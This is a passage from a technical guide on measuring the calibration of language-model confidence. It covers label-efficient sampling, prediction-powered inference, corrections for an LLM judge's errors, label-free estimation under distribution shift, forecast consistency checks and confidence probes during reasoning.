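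A different split of the labels is better when the main aim is to estimate overall accuracy. Neyman allocation gives each group a share proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes, √(a(1 − a)), where a is the group's accuracy. In the example, this means 61, 52 and 37 labels, with a margin of 6.4 points on overall accuracy, compared with 7.0 for a simple random sample and 7.4 for the sample that favours the top group. The accuracies are not known in advance, so the builder has to guess them from the confidences or a pilot sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) analyses audits that group answers by the model's own confidence, using either fixed shares or shares learned from a pilot. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies approximate Neyman allocation to benchmark questions.

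More generally, active testing uses a model that needs little computation to predict which labels will be most informative, then weights the results to correct the bias from choosing labels this way. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the computation needed to choose the labels and also estimates the accuracy of the result during labelling. For a tool with three confidence levels, simple groups give much of the benefit and are easier to check.

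### Combining a few trusted labels with many automatic ones

Another language model can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but its marks contain errors. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), uses a small trusted sample to correct them. Let Y be the expert's mark and Ŷ the automatic judge's, each 1 or 0. The estimate of accuracy is

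λ × (average Ŷ on the unlabelled answers) + (average of Y − λŶ on the labelled answers).

The original method uses λ = 1. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the expert's labels. For any λ fixed in advance, the judge's errors cancel on average because the formula adds its marks in one term and subtracts them in another.

Say the judge accepts 86% of 5,000 unlabelled answers at 0.95. On 50 labelled ones, the expert accepts 44 and the judge 42. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.86 + (0.88 − 0.84) = 0.90. (The overall bias test has a similar form, with the tool's own confidence in place of the judge's marks.)

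When there are far more unlabelled answers than the n labelled ones, the variance of the estimate is

[Var(Y) + λ²Var(Ŷ) − 2λCov(Y, Ŷ)] / n.

With λ = 1, PPI therefore saves labels only if the covariance between the two sets of marks is more than half the variance of the judge's marks. The best λ is Cov(Y, Ŷ)/Var(Ŷ), which reduces the variance of the estimate to (1 − ρ²)Var(Y)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the expert's and the judge's marks. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of labels needed.

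If a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, its marks have a correlation of 0.70 with the truth in the top group. With 50 labels, using these marks with λ = 0.66 reduces the margin from 9 points to 6.4. A margin of 3 points then takes about 230 labels instead of 450. A fairly good judge therefore reduces the margin about as much as doubling the number of labels would, however many answers it marks.

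The builder has to estimate λ. *PPI++* (2023) does this automatically and describes the result as "essentially never worse" than using the labels alone. That holds for large samples, but *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that in small ones the error in λ can outweigh the benefit. For normally distributed data, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.35 for 10 labels and 0.14 for 50. Right-or-wrong marks aren't normally distributed, so these thresholds are only a rough guide, but a judge with a correlation of 0.7 is well above both.

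Some judges are not good enough to help. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), where the trusted labels were workers' ratings, adding the judges' predictions typically left the spread of the estimates unchanged while making the intervals wider at every labelling budget. If a judge gives graded scores on a distorted scale, simulations in *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) show that recalibrating the scores first can help. The labelled answers used for the correction must also not be used to build the judge, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. A builder who rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the expert on 50 answers needs newly labelled answers for the correction.

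### Correcting for a judge's error rates

The other common correction works from the judge's two error rates. If accuracy is θ and the judge accepts a share q₁ of right answers and rejects a share q₀ of wrong ones, the share it accepts is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

With q₁ = 0.95, q₀ = 0.80 and θ = 0.88, this gives 0.836 + 0.024 = 0.86. Solving for θ recovers the true accuracy:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1) = 0.66/0.75 = 0.88.

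An error of 2 points looks harmless, but the same judge distorts the other groups differently.

| Confidence | True accuracy | Share the judge accepts | True gap | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.86 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.73 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.54 | −0.05 | +0.04 |

This judge understates accuracies above 0.80 and overstates those below it, so the bottom group looks underconfident when it is overconfident. The ECE computed from the judge's marks doesn't reveal this error because it happens to equal the true value, 0.075.

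*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) applies the correction to each mark before computing ECE. An acceptance counts as (1 − 0.20)/0.75 = 1.07 and a rejection as (0 − 0.20)/0.75 = −0.27, and these values average to the true accuracy in each group. The resulting ECE still contains errors from binning, sampling and the estimated error rates.

Estimating the error rates takes expert labels, and dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 magnifies any mistake in the estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that accounts for this. Applied to the top group, with 100 expert labels and unlimited judge marks, its variance formula gives a margin of 7.3 points if half the labelled answers are right and half are wrong. The paper's rule for dividing the labels, which here means about 75 right answers and 25 wrong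 ones, lowers the margin to 6.3 points. Using the 100 labels without a judge gives 6.4, and PPI with the best λ gives 4.5. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be about 92% accurate before this correction beats expert labels alone in that group. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

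Unlike PPI, the error-rate correction can use labels from data with a different accuracy. If the labels came from a group with an accuracy of 0.70, PPI with λ = 1 would estimate 0.86 + (0.70 − 0.725) = 0.835 for the top group. The error-rate correction would still give 0.88 if the judge's error rates were the same in both groups. PPI is the better choice when the labels are a random sample of the answers in question, and the error-rate correction is better when they come from elsewhere.

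*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how heavily results can depend on the constant-rate assumption. The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether the two items in a pair were similar. They measured its error rates on 164 labelled pairs and used them to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. Their intervals include the uncertainty in the error rates but still rely on the rates being the same for all the pairs.

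### When the judge shares the model's errors

The judge's error rates probably vary with the tool's confidence. The wrong answers in the top confidence group are often ones that the model repeats on every run, and a judge trained on similar data may accept them too. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right answers in every group, and 20% of wrong answers overall but 60% of those in the top group. If 88% of the top group's answers are right, the judge accepts 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.60 = 0.908 of them. Correcting with the overall rates then gives an estimated accuracy of (0.908 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20) = 0.94, so a tool that assigns this group a confidence of 0.95 appears almost perfectly calibrated even though its true accuracy is 0.88.

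Kim and colleagues report that shared errors inflate a judge's accuracy estimates most when the model and judge come from the same company or family. They advise measuring the error for each pairing of model and judge. For calibration, the builder should also measure it within each confidence group, starting with the answers that the tool will accept automatically.

Adding judges helps less than it seems to. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation r, the panel is worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured r = 0.21 among ten judges, so the ten were worth about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth 2.2. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent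 errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised scoring model, although disagreement among the human raters may explain some of these.

Judge errors also affect comparisons between confidence methods. Errors unrelated to confidence pull every AUROC towards 0.5. With the same 95% and 20% rates in every group, the example tool's AUROC of 0.72 would appear as 0.67. If the errors are related to confidence, they can favour one method over another. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) traces one such case to answer length. Some word-overlap measures give long answers lower scores, and so does whole-answer probability, so the two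 agree for reasons unrelated to truth. Answer length alone was a competitive confidence score under such measures, but it came last when language models marked the answers. The paper recommends language models as judges but warns against using the same model to mark answers and to supply the confidence.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) found that only 14 of 61 papers that used automatic marking had checked it against human marks. It then compared seven confidence methods on questions that people had also marked. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, stated confidence was the best method by the human marks, with an AUROC of 0.92. With automatic judges that agreed well with people, its AUROC was on average 0.11 lower. With poor judges, the method that was worst for Qwen2.5-7B by the human marks gained 0.29 AUROC and usually ranked near the top.

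Judges with similar overall accuracy often ranked the methods differently, so Ilia and Aziz advise testing a judge on the comparison it will be used for. A builder with 100 expert labels can do this by computing each method's AUROC on the same answers, once with the expert's marks and once with the judge's. If the order of the methods changes, the builder can't rely on the judge's marks on the remaining answers to determine which method is best.

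## Checking calibration when no answers can be labelled

Some builders cannot get even 50 answers marked by experts. A forecast about next year has no outcome yet, and there may be no one able to mark answers about an unfamiliar system. These builders still have unlabelled answers from the new task and perhaps labelled answers from an older one. Checking calibration with these requires an assumption about how the two tasks are related.

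### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a shop's support tool answers on every run that customers have 30 days to return a product. After the model's training ended, the shop may have kept that period or cut it to 14 days. The correct answer differs between these two cases, but the questions, sampled answers and hidden states are identical, and so is the output of any second model that processes them.

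Now take a whole group of answers with a confidence of 0.95, and suppose their accuracy is 0.95 in the first world and 0.88 in the second. A label-free estimator uses only data that both worlds share, so it returns the same number e in both. Since

|e − 0.95| + |e − 0.88| ≥ 0.07,

the estimate is off by at least 0.035 in one of them. Likewise, a confidence assigned without labels can be calibrated in at most one of the two worlds. More samples or a better probe won't help, because they only add data that are the same in both.

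*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete knowledge of the labelled source data and the target inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target. Assumptions must also leave only one possible relationship between the target inputs and their correct answers. If two relationships remain possible, some classifier has a different accuracy under each, although the data are the same.

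This argument shows only that unlabelled data alone can't establish that a label-free estimate is right. The estimate may still be right in the actual world. An assumption, such as that the shop hasn't changed its rules, can rule out one of the worlds. A check without labels can also find some sets of confidences that are wrong in every world, such as 0.9 for each of two contradictory answers. The argument doesn't apply to questions whose answers follow from logic alone. For example, a program can verify a formal proof, and the result serves as a label.

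Two common assumptions can lead to very different conclusions from the same data. After recalibration on the source task, the 1,000-question example tool gave 500 answers a confidence of 0.88, 300 a confidence of 0.70 and 200 a confidence of 0.45. In each group, the confidence exactly equalled the fraction of answers that were correct. Suppose the corresponding counts on an unlabelled target task are 413, 315 and 272.

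| Confidence | Target answers | Accuracy if each confidence level keeps its accuracy | Accuracy if right and wrong answers each keep their mix of confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 413 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 0.70 | 315 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 272 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The tool is still perfectly calibrated under the simple form of covariate shift assumed in the third column, but badly overconfident under the label shift assumed in the last column. Garg and colleagues prove for a similar example that any method that is right under one assumption is wrong under the other.

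### Reweighting labelled answers under covariate shift

Covariate shift can change calibration even when accuracy on each type of question stays the same. Suppose 400 of the 500 source answers with confidence 0.88 are about definitions and have an accuracy of 0.95, while the other 100 are about deadlines and have an accuracy of 0.60. If half the target answers with this confidence are about deadlines, the overall accuracy at this confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.775. The builder can calculate this from the source labels by weighting each deadline answer by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each definition answer by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

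Real data don't come sorted into two types. Probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE), introduced by Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, therefore learns the weights. The user trains a classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs. If h(x) is its probability that input x comes from the target, and there are n_s source and n_t target examples, the weight of a source example is

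w(x) = (n_s/n_t) × h(x)/(1 − h(x)).

The user then fits a recalibration function to the source labels with these weights and applies it to the target scores. The function's average output estimates accuracy on the target data. To check calibration, the user can compare the tool's original confidence with the function's output at each confidence level.

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on more than 900 combinations of dataset and model from US census data, and it gave the best estimates of accuracy, F1 score and AUROC. In an earlier version of the paper, they prove that the error in estimated accuracy is at most the average calibration error that remains after reweighting, but measuring that remaining error on the target data would require labels. PAPE's advantage over simpler methods may also depend on the data. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*,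 Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found in experiments with synthetic data that plain average confidence often beat more complex estimators and that the best choice varied heavily from case to case.

PAPE can fail if the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes, as it does when the shop shortens its returns period. It can also fail if the target contains inputs unlike any in the source. With hidden states as inputs, a classifier could probably separate public trivia from contract questions almost perfectly. Nearly all the source answers would then get weights close to zero, and the estimate would depend on the few with larger weights. A builder can detect this problem without labels by computing (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted labels that would be as informative. In the example with definitions and deadlines, the result is about 320 for the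 500 labels. If the result is 10 for 1,000 labels, the builder shouldn't use the estimate.

### Estimating calibration error under label shift

*LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024) estimates calibration error under label shift. Its labels are the classes of inputs, such as the number of stars in a product review. A decision-support tool could instead use two classes, right answers and wrong answers.

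The first step is to estimate how common each class is in the target. In the example, 59.5% of right source answers and 23.1% of wrong ones had a confidence of 0.88. On the target, 41.3% of all answers do. If π is the target accuracy, then

0.595π + 0.231(1 − π) = 0.413,

which gives π = 0.50. Right answers are therefore ω = 0.50/0.74 = 0.676 times as common as before. The estimated accuracy at confidence z is

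ω × (share of source answers that are right and have confidence z) / (share of target answers with confidence z).

At 0.88, this value is 0.676 × 0.44/0.413 = 0.72, as in the table. The estimated calibration error is the average gap between this value and z over the target examples and classes. LaSCal then chooses the temperature that minimizes this error.

Popordanoska and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews, using a target set in which ratings of one to five stars were equally common. For one small language model, DistilRoBERTa, ECE was 0.191 before calibration, 0.035 after temperature scaling on source labels and 0.028 after LaSCal, so most of the improvement came from ordinary recalibration on the source. LaSCal's advantage was much larger on a set of images in 100 classes, where its class-by-class calibration error was 5.9 on the paper's scale, compared with 28.5 for temperature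 scaling on the source.

The estimator needs about 4,000 examples to be accurate, and the weights can be unreliable for rare classes. With only 1,000 examples, it tended to overestimate the calibration error, which is safer than underestimating it.

The French probe tested by Kyriakou and colleagues shows how the assumption can fail. Its calibration worsened on Spanish even though the model was equally accurate in both languages. With equal accuracy, ω should be 1, so a correct adjustment for label shift would change nothing. If all the Spanish scores had shifted down, the formula would have wrongly estimated a drop in accuracy.

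The unlabelled data can sometimes show that the label-shift assumption is false. Under label shift, a single accuracy, here 0.50, has to fit the shares at all three confidence levels. No accuracy would have fitted counts of 413, 200 and 387. A good fit doesn't confirm the assumption, since the counts in the table fit both columns.

Methods that allow both kinds of shift at once must make other assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes that only the labels and a few features shift, and this assumption can be enough to determine performance. But *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports that methods based on it did poorly in its tests when performance changed a lot, which is when a builder most needs a warning.

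### Carrying over a confidence threshold

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), proposed by Garg and colleagues, uses no weights. It takes a score such as the model's highest class probability and finds the threshold t at which the share of source examples scoring above t equals the source accuracy. The predicted target accuracy is the share of target examples scoring above t. If 740 of 1,000 source answers are right, the builder sets t so that 740 of the 1,000 score above it. If 600 of 1,000 target answers score above t, the predicted accuracy is 0.60.

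Some answers above the threshold will be wrong and some below it will be right. These two groups are equal in size on the source, and ATC assumes they are also equal in size on the target. ATC estimates a single accuracy for all answers, so a builder can compare it with mean confidence to detect overall bias but can't use it to check each confidence level.

On new versions of the ImageNet photographs, ATC's predictions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. On Amazon reviews, ATC was off by 1.6 points and average confidence by 2.4. ATC did much worse when the target classes contained kinds of object that were missing from training. It was then off by 7 to 18 points, depending on the dataset, and average confidence was off by 22 to 30.

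Garg and colleagues also prove that ATC works in a simple model where the correlation between a misleading feature and the correct answer changes. In the same model, ATC overestimates accuracy if the most clear-cut examples are missing from the target data.

Results were less reassuring in a medical test of misleading features. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) added white bars to chest X-rays so that the bars matched the diagnosis in 80% of the training images. When the bars matched the diagnosis less often in the test images, ATC and the other methods detected a fall in performance but underestimated it. All the methods also performed poorly when the share of patients with the disease changed. Without a deliberate shift, the average error in estimated accuracy was 0.7 points on images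 from the same hospital data and 5 points on images from other collections.

### Inferring accuracy from disagreement

A builder with no labelled source data can use several predictors instead, provided that their errors are independent. For yes-or-no questions, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the accuracies of three predictors. Two predictors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate of the first two is

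a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

which rearranges to 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). The three pairs give three such equations, and solving them gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1).

If the agreement rates a₁₂, a₁₃ and a₂₃ are 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62, the right side is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so p₁ is either 0.9 or 0.1. The agreement rates can't determine which value is correct, because three predictors with all their answers reversed would agree just as often. So the builder also has to assume the predictors do better than chance. To check calibration, the builder would repeat the calculation within each confidence group.

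Shared errors, which are common among language models, make the accuracy estimates too high. Suppose the three predictors have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 but are all wrong on the same 10% of questions and make independent errors on the rest. Their agreement rates rise to 0.90, 0.80 and 0.744, and the formula gives accuracies of over 0.99, 0.90 and 0.80. Each estimate is about 10 percentage points too high, and this error can't be detected from the agreement rates.

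Another approach is to train the same model twice with different random seeds and use the rate at which the two copies disagree as an estimate of the error rate. In tests by Garg and colleagues, this estimate was off by 5 to 6 points on new versions of ImageNet, 18 points on Amazon reviews and 24 points on handwritten digits from new sources. Two answers sampled from one language model can be compared in a similar way, but their disagreement rate equals the error rate only if the average proxy gap is zero.

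Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, check a model with a group of other models, which they try to make disagree with it where it is wrong. They train the group on the original training data and flag the test examples where too few of them agree with the original model. They then give each flagged example a different answer, retrain the group partly on those answers, and repeat. The estimated accuracy is the share of examples left unflagged.

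The researchers prove that the estimate is close if the group is usually right where the original model is right, keeps disagreeing with it on flagged examples, and gives either correct or varied answers on its remaining errors. On wildlife camera photographs, one version reduced the estimation error by at least 70% compared with earlier methods. But the last condition fails when every model in the group has learned the same misconception, and a builder can't test for this without knowing which answers are wrong.

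### What has been tried on language models

The text experiments in these studies used small language models from 2018 and 2019, such as BERT and DistilBERT, to sort reviews or comments into fixed classes. Recent work such as *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) still concentrates on image classifiers. These results may not carry over to models that write their own answers, because those answers don't come from a fixed list and the same wording can be right for one question and wrong for another.

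The transfer experiments with probes are closer to how a decision-support tool would be used, and they give little reason to trust either shift assumption by default. For instance, changing the question format made many probes worse at ranking answers, which label shift alone would not do.

A builder with several labelled tasks can test the method by treating each task in turn as unlabelled and comparing the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy. It also helps to calculate the estimate twice, once assuming covariate shift and once assuming label shift. If the two estimates differ, like the 0.71 and 0.50 in the table, the builder should report both or find someone to mark a few answers.

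### Consistency checks for forecasts

Forecasts can't be labelled until the outcomes are known, but forecasts of related events must be consistent with each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) defines ten checks based on this requirement, four of which appear below. F is the forecast probability, P is the event that a supplier delivers late, and Q is the event that a project misses its deadline.

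| Check | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.80 + 0.20 = 1 |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.80 + 0.74 = 0.82 + 0.72 |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 |
| Expected evidence | F(Q) = F(Q given P) × F(P) + F(Q given not P) × F(not P) | 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74 |

A failed consistency check shows that at least one forecast is wrong, even before the outcome is known. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. Exactly one of them will come true, so the squared errors will add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Forecasts of 0.5 for both would give a total of 0.50. In general, if the two forecasts sum to 1 + d, subtracting d/2 from each lowers the total squared error by d²/2, whichever way the event turns out.

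A set that contains every question and its negation can reveal miscalibration without labels. Exactly half the events in the set will happen, so if the average forecast is 0.55, the ECE on that set must be at least 0.05. A single pair whose probabilities don't sum to 1 isn't enough to prove miscalibration, but sums that are too high or too low on average are. The check needs no assumption about distribution shift, as long as each negation is exactly the opposite of its question.

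Models rarely give exactly the same forecast twice, so the checks need some tolerance. Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as prices for bets and measure the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. For the negation check, with p = F(P) and q = F(not P), the profit is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

The profit is 0.01, the smallest violation that counts as a failure, for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, but the profit is nearly six times as large because errors near 0 and 1 matter more on this scale. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of pairs based on prediction-market questions and 52% of pairs based on news articles.

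Passing the checks proves much less, because coherence shows only that the forecasts would be right in some possible world. The forecasts about the supplier and the project fit together because they all come from one set of assumed probabilities. If suppliers in such cases deliver late 30% of the time, the forecast of 0.80 is badly overconfident but still passes every check. Another forecaster could start from 0.30 and pass them all too. A forecaster that gives 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

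Consistency may still help to compare forecasters. Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, with and without written reasoning, and compared their consistency violations with their later Brier scores. For the conditional check, the correlation was 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions, so more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. For the negation check, it was 0.60 on market questions but −0.36 on news questions. Part of the relationship arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. The number of forecasters was also small.

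Researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent on a chosen check. Violations of that check fell, but the forecasts did not reliably improve on the other checks or become more accurate, as measured by the Brier score. Similarly, a probe can satisfy the negation loss in contrast-consistent search without tracking truth. A builder who uses some of these checks to adjust or train a model should therefore keep others for testing, and should treat a pass on those as weak evidence at best.

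## Estimating confidence while a model is reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so a tool can estimate confidence before the reasoning starts, whenever the model reaches a tentative answer, or at the end. Estimates made partway through can save computation by letting the tool stop the reasoning once an answer looks reliable or abandon an attempt that is going badly.

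### What each estimate refers to

*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after a chain of reasoning. The confidence stated before should match how often the model solves the question, and the confidence stated after should reflect whether the particular answer it reached is right.

Suppose a model picks a sound method in 60% of its chains and is then right 95% of the time. In the other 40%, it picks a poor method and is right 30% of the time. Before the chain, the correct confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.69. After the chain, it is 0.95 or 0.30, depending on the method.

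The model's own token probabilities may match neither number, because they depend on everything the chain has already assumed. In the treaty example, a chain might begin by assuming the question is about the Peace of Westphalia. The model will then give 1648 a probability close to 1, even if that assumption has only a 70% chance of being right.

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) measures this build-up by adding the reasoning steps one at a time, telling the model to answer after each, and recording the probability it gives to the answer it reaches at the end of the chain. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tested models that take both images and text, this probability rose at almost the same rate whether the final answer was right or wrong. Rising confidence during a chain is therefore weak evidence that the answer is correct.

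### Probes at intermediate answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer in a reasoning chain was correct. They split the chains wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often marks a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash then found the answer in each segment and checked it against the known correct answer, so the method needs labels. Up to 1,000 training questions per dataset gave about 4,000 to 9,000 labelled segments.

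The probe uses the last layer's hidden state at the end of a segment. The researchers tested six open models on three mathematics datasets and one logic dataset. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the ECE was below 0.10 in 18 of the 24 model-dataset combinations and at most 0.14 in the rest. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.84 on the mathematics datasets but 0.67 on the logic dataset.

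The table shows how that model's probes transferred to MATH, a set of competition problems, and to the harder AIME competition.

| Probe trained on | AUROC on MATH | ECE on MATH | AUROC on AIME | ECE on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| MATH | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Logic (KnowLogic) | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

The logic probe ranked AIME answers as well as a probe trained on AIME (0.80), but its ECE was three times as high. Differences in accuracy between the datasets may explain some of the poor calibration, since about 35% of the intermediate answers were right on AIME, compared with 77% on MATH. They can't explain all of it, because 44% were right on logic, which is fairly close to AIME. The AIME test set has only 30 problems, so these figures are imprecise.

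Hidden states also contain some information about whether the model's answer will be correct before it reaches that answer. On MATH, a probe was 79% accurate at the end of a segment, 69% halfway through and 65% after the first tenth. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found a signal within the first few reasoning tokens. Some of this early signal may be visible in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. After 48 tokens, before any answer had appeared, a probe predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a word-based classifier that used the prompt and the same tokens. Only 45 of the 412 answers in this test were wrong.

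### Errors that the rest of the chain builds on

A single AUROC can hide large differences between kinds of error. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studied wrong answers by 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. The researchers had the model write several new continuations from many points in each reasoning chain and counted how many reached the known correct answer.

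In some wrong chains, the model could still reach a correct answer from every point the researchers checked. In others, it could do so until one step, such as a sign error, after which at most about one continuation in ten succeeded. They also trained a probe on final-answer labels and counted an error as missed if the probe gave the wrong answer at least a 0.5 probability of being correct. For the larger model, the probe missed 47% of errors in the first kind of chain and 81% in the second.

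This may be because the reasoning after a sign error can be sound, so the end of the chain looks like the end of a correct one. The hidden states still contain information about the error, though. A second probe, trained on how often continuations succeeded, scored the chains with one fatal step lower than the others.

The first probe was well calibrated overall because most chains were right and the missed errors had little effect on the average. Its AUROC was 0.81, only slightly above the 0.77 of a classifier for the larger model that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the chain backtracks. No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that guessed a point late in the chain. A sudden drop in a probe's confidence therefore does not reliably show where the reasoning went wrong.

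### Stopping when confidence is high

Zhang and colleagues used their probe to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the first intermediate answer whose confidence passed a threshold. On MATH, a threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens and kept accuracy at 88.6%, the same as with full chains. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24%, with accuracy at 88.2%. At 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, while stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% for a similar number of tokens. These results come from one model on one dataset, and developers would need labels to choose a threshold for their own task.

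Good calibration across all intermediate answers doesn't guarantee good calibration at the stopping point. Suppose 100 chains each reach a first answer with a confidence of 0.9, and 80 of these answers are right. If the model rechecks each right answer twice, repeating it with the same confidence each time, but drops each wrong answer at once, the data contain 240 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Accuracy at a confidence of 0.9 is then 92%, but a tool that stops at the first answer will be right only 80% of the time. To avoid this, a builder should recalibrate using only the answers at which the tool would have stopped.

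Other stopping rules need no trained probe. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes DEER, which prompts the model for a trial answer at words such as "wait" and ends the reasoning if the average confidence of the trial answer's tokens is high enough. This confidence also depends on any assumptions made earlier in the reasoning.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, compared stopping methods on five models, using mathematics, science, code and factual questions. They cut reasoning chains at random points and sampled eight answers at each. Accuracy sometimes fell later in the chain by more than their model of random variation predicted, so more reasoning can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Some models kept reasoning inside the final answer after the program had ended the chain, which used up some of the tokens saved by stopping early.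 Trial answers also use tokens, especially for code, where one answer averaged about 600.

### Agreement between continuations

Sampling several continuations from the same point gives a confidence signal without labels. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) cuts each finished chain of thought after 75% of its tokens, has the model write the rest again, and checks whether it reaches the same answer. Each check uses about a quarter as many tokens as a new chain.

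The researchers tested five reasoning models on four sets of mathematics and science problems. Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and problem set. Within a single problem, reappearance separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.80 in 19 of the 20 combinations, and it was the best of the signals compared in 15. When the researchers gave repeated answers more weight in a vote, they needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens to get close to the best accuracy of ordinary majority voting.

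However, wrong answers also reappeared 14% to 62% of the time, so how strongly a match suggests a right answer depends on the task. The table uses the rates for GPT-OSS-120B. Its last two columns are calculated from those rates with Bayes' rule, assuming an answer has a 50% chance of being right before the check.

| Problems | Right answers that reappear | Wrong answers that reappear | Chance of being right after a match | After a mismatch |
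|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% | 0.61 | 0.11 |

Calculating these probabilities requires labels, because the two rates can't be measured without knowing which answers are right. Agreement between continuations can therefore replace labels for ranking answers, but not for calibrating confidence in them. BASC could use this agreement as its data, but the proxy gap might be larger than with two separate chains, because both continuations share any mistake made before the cut.

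### Filtering samples by token confidence

Another label-free approach uses the token probabilities within each chain to decide which chains should count in a vote. The best-known example is DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence*. At each position, it takes the k most probable next tokens and computes

token confidence = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ.

With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11. The score is higher when one token dominates, because the alternatives then have very small probabilities. It can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability.

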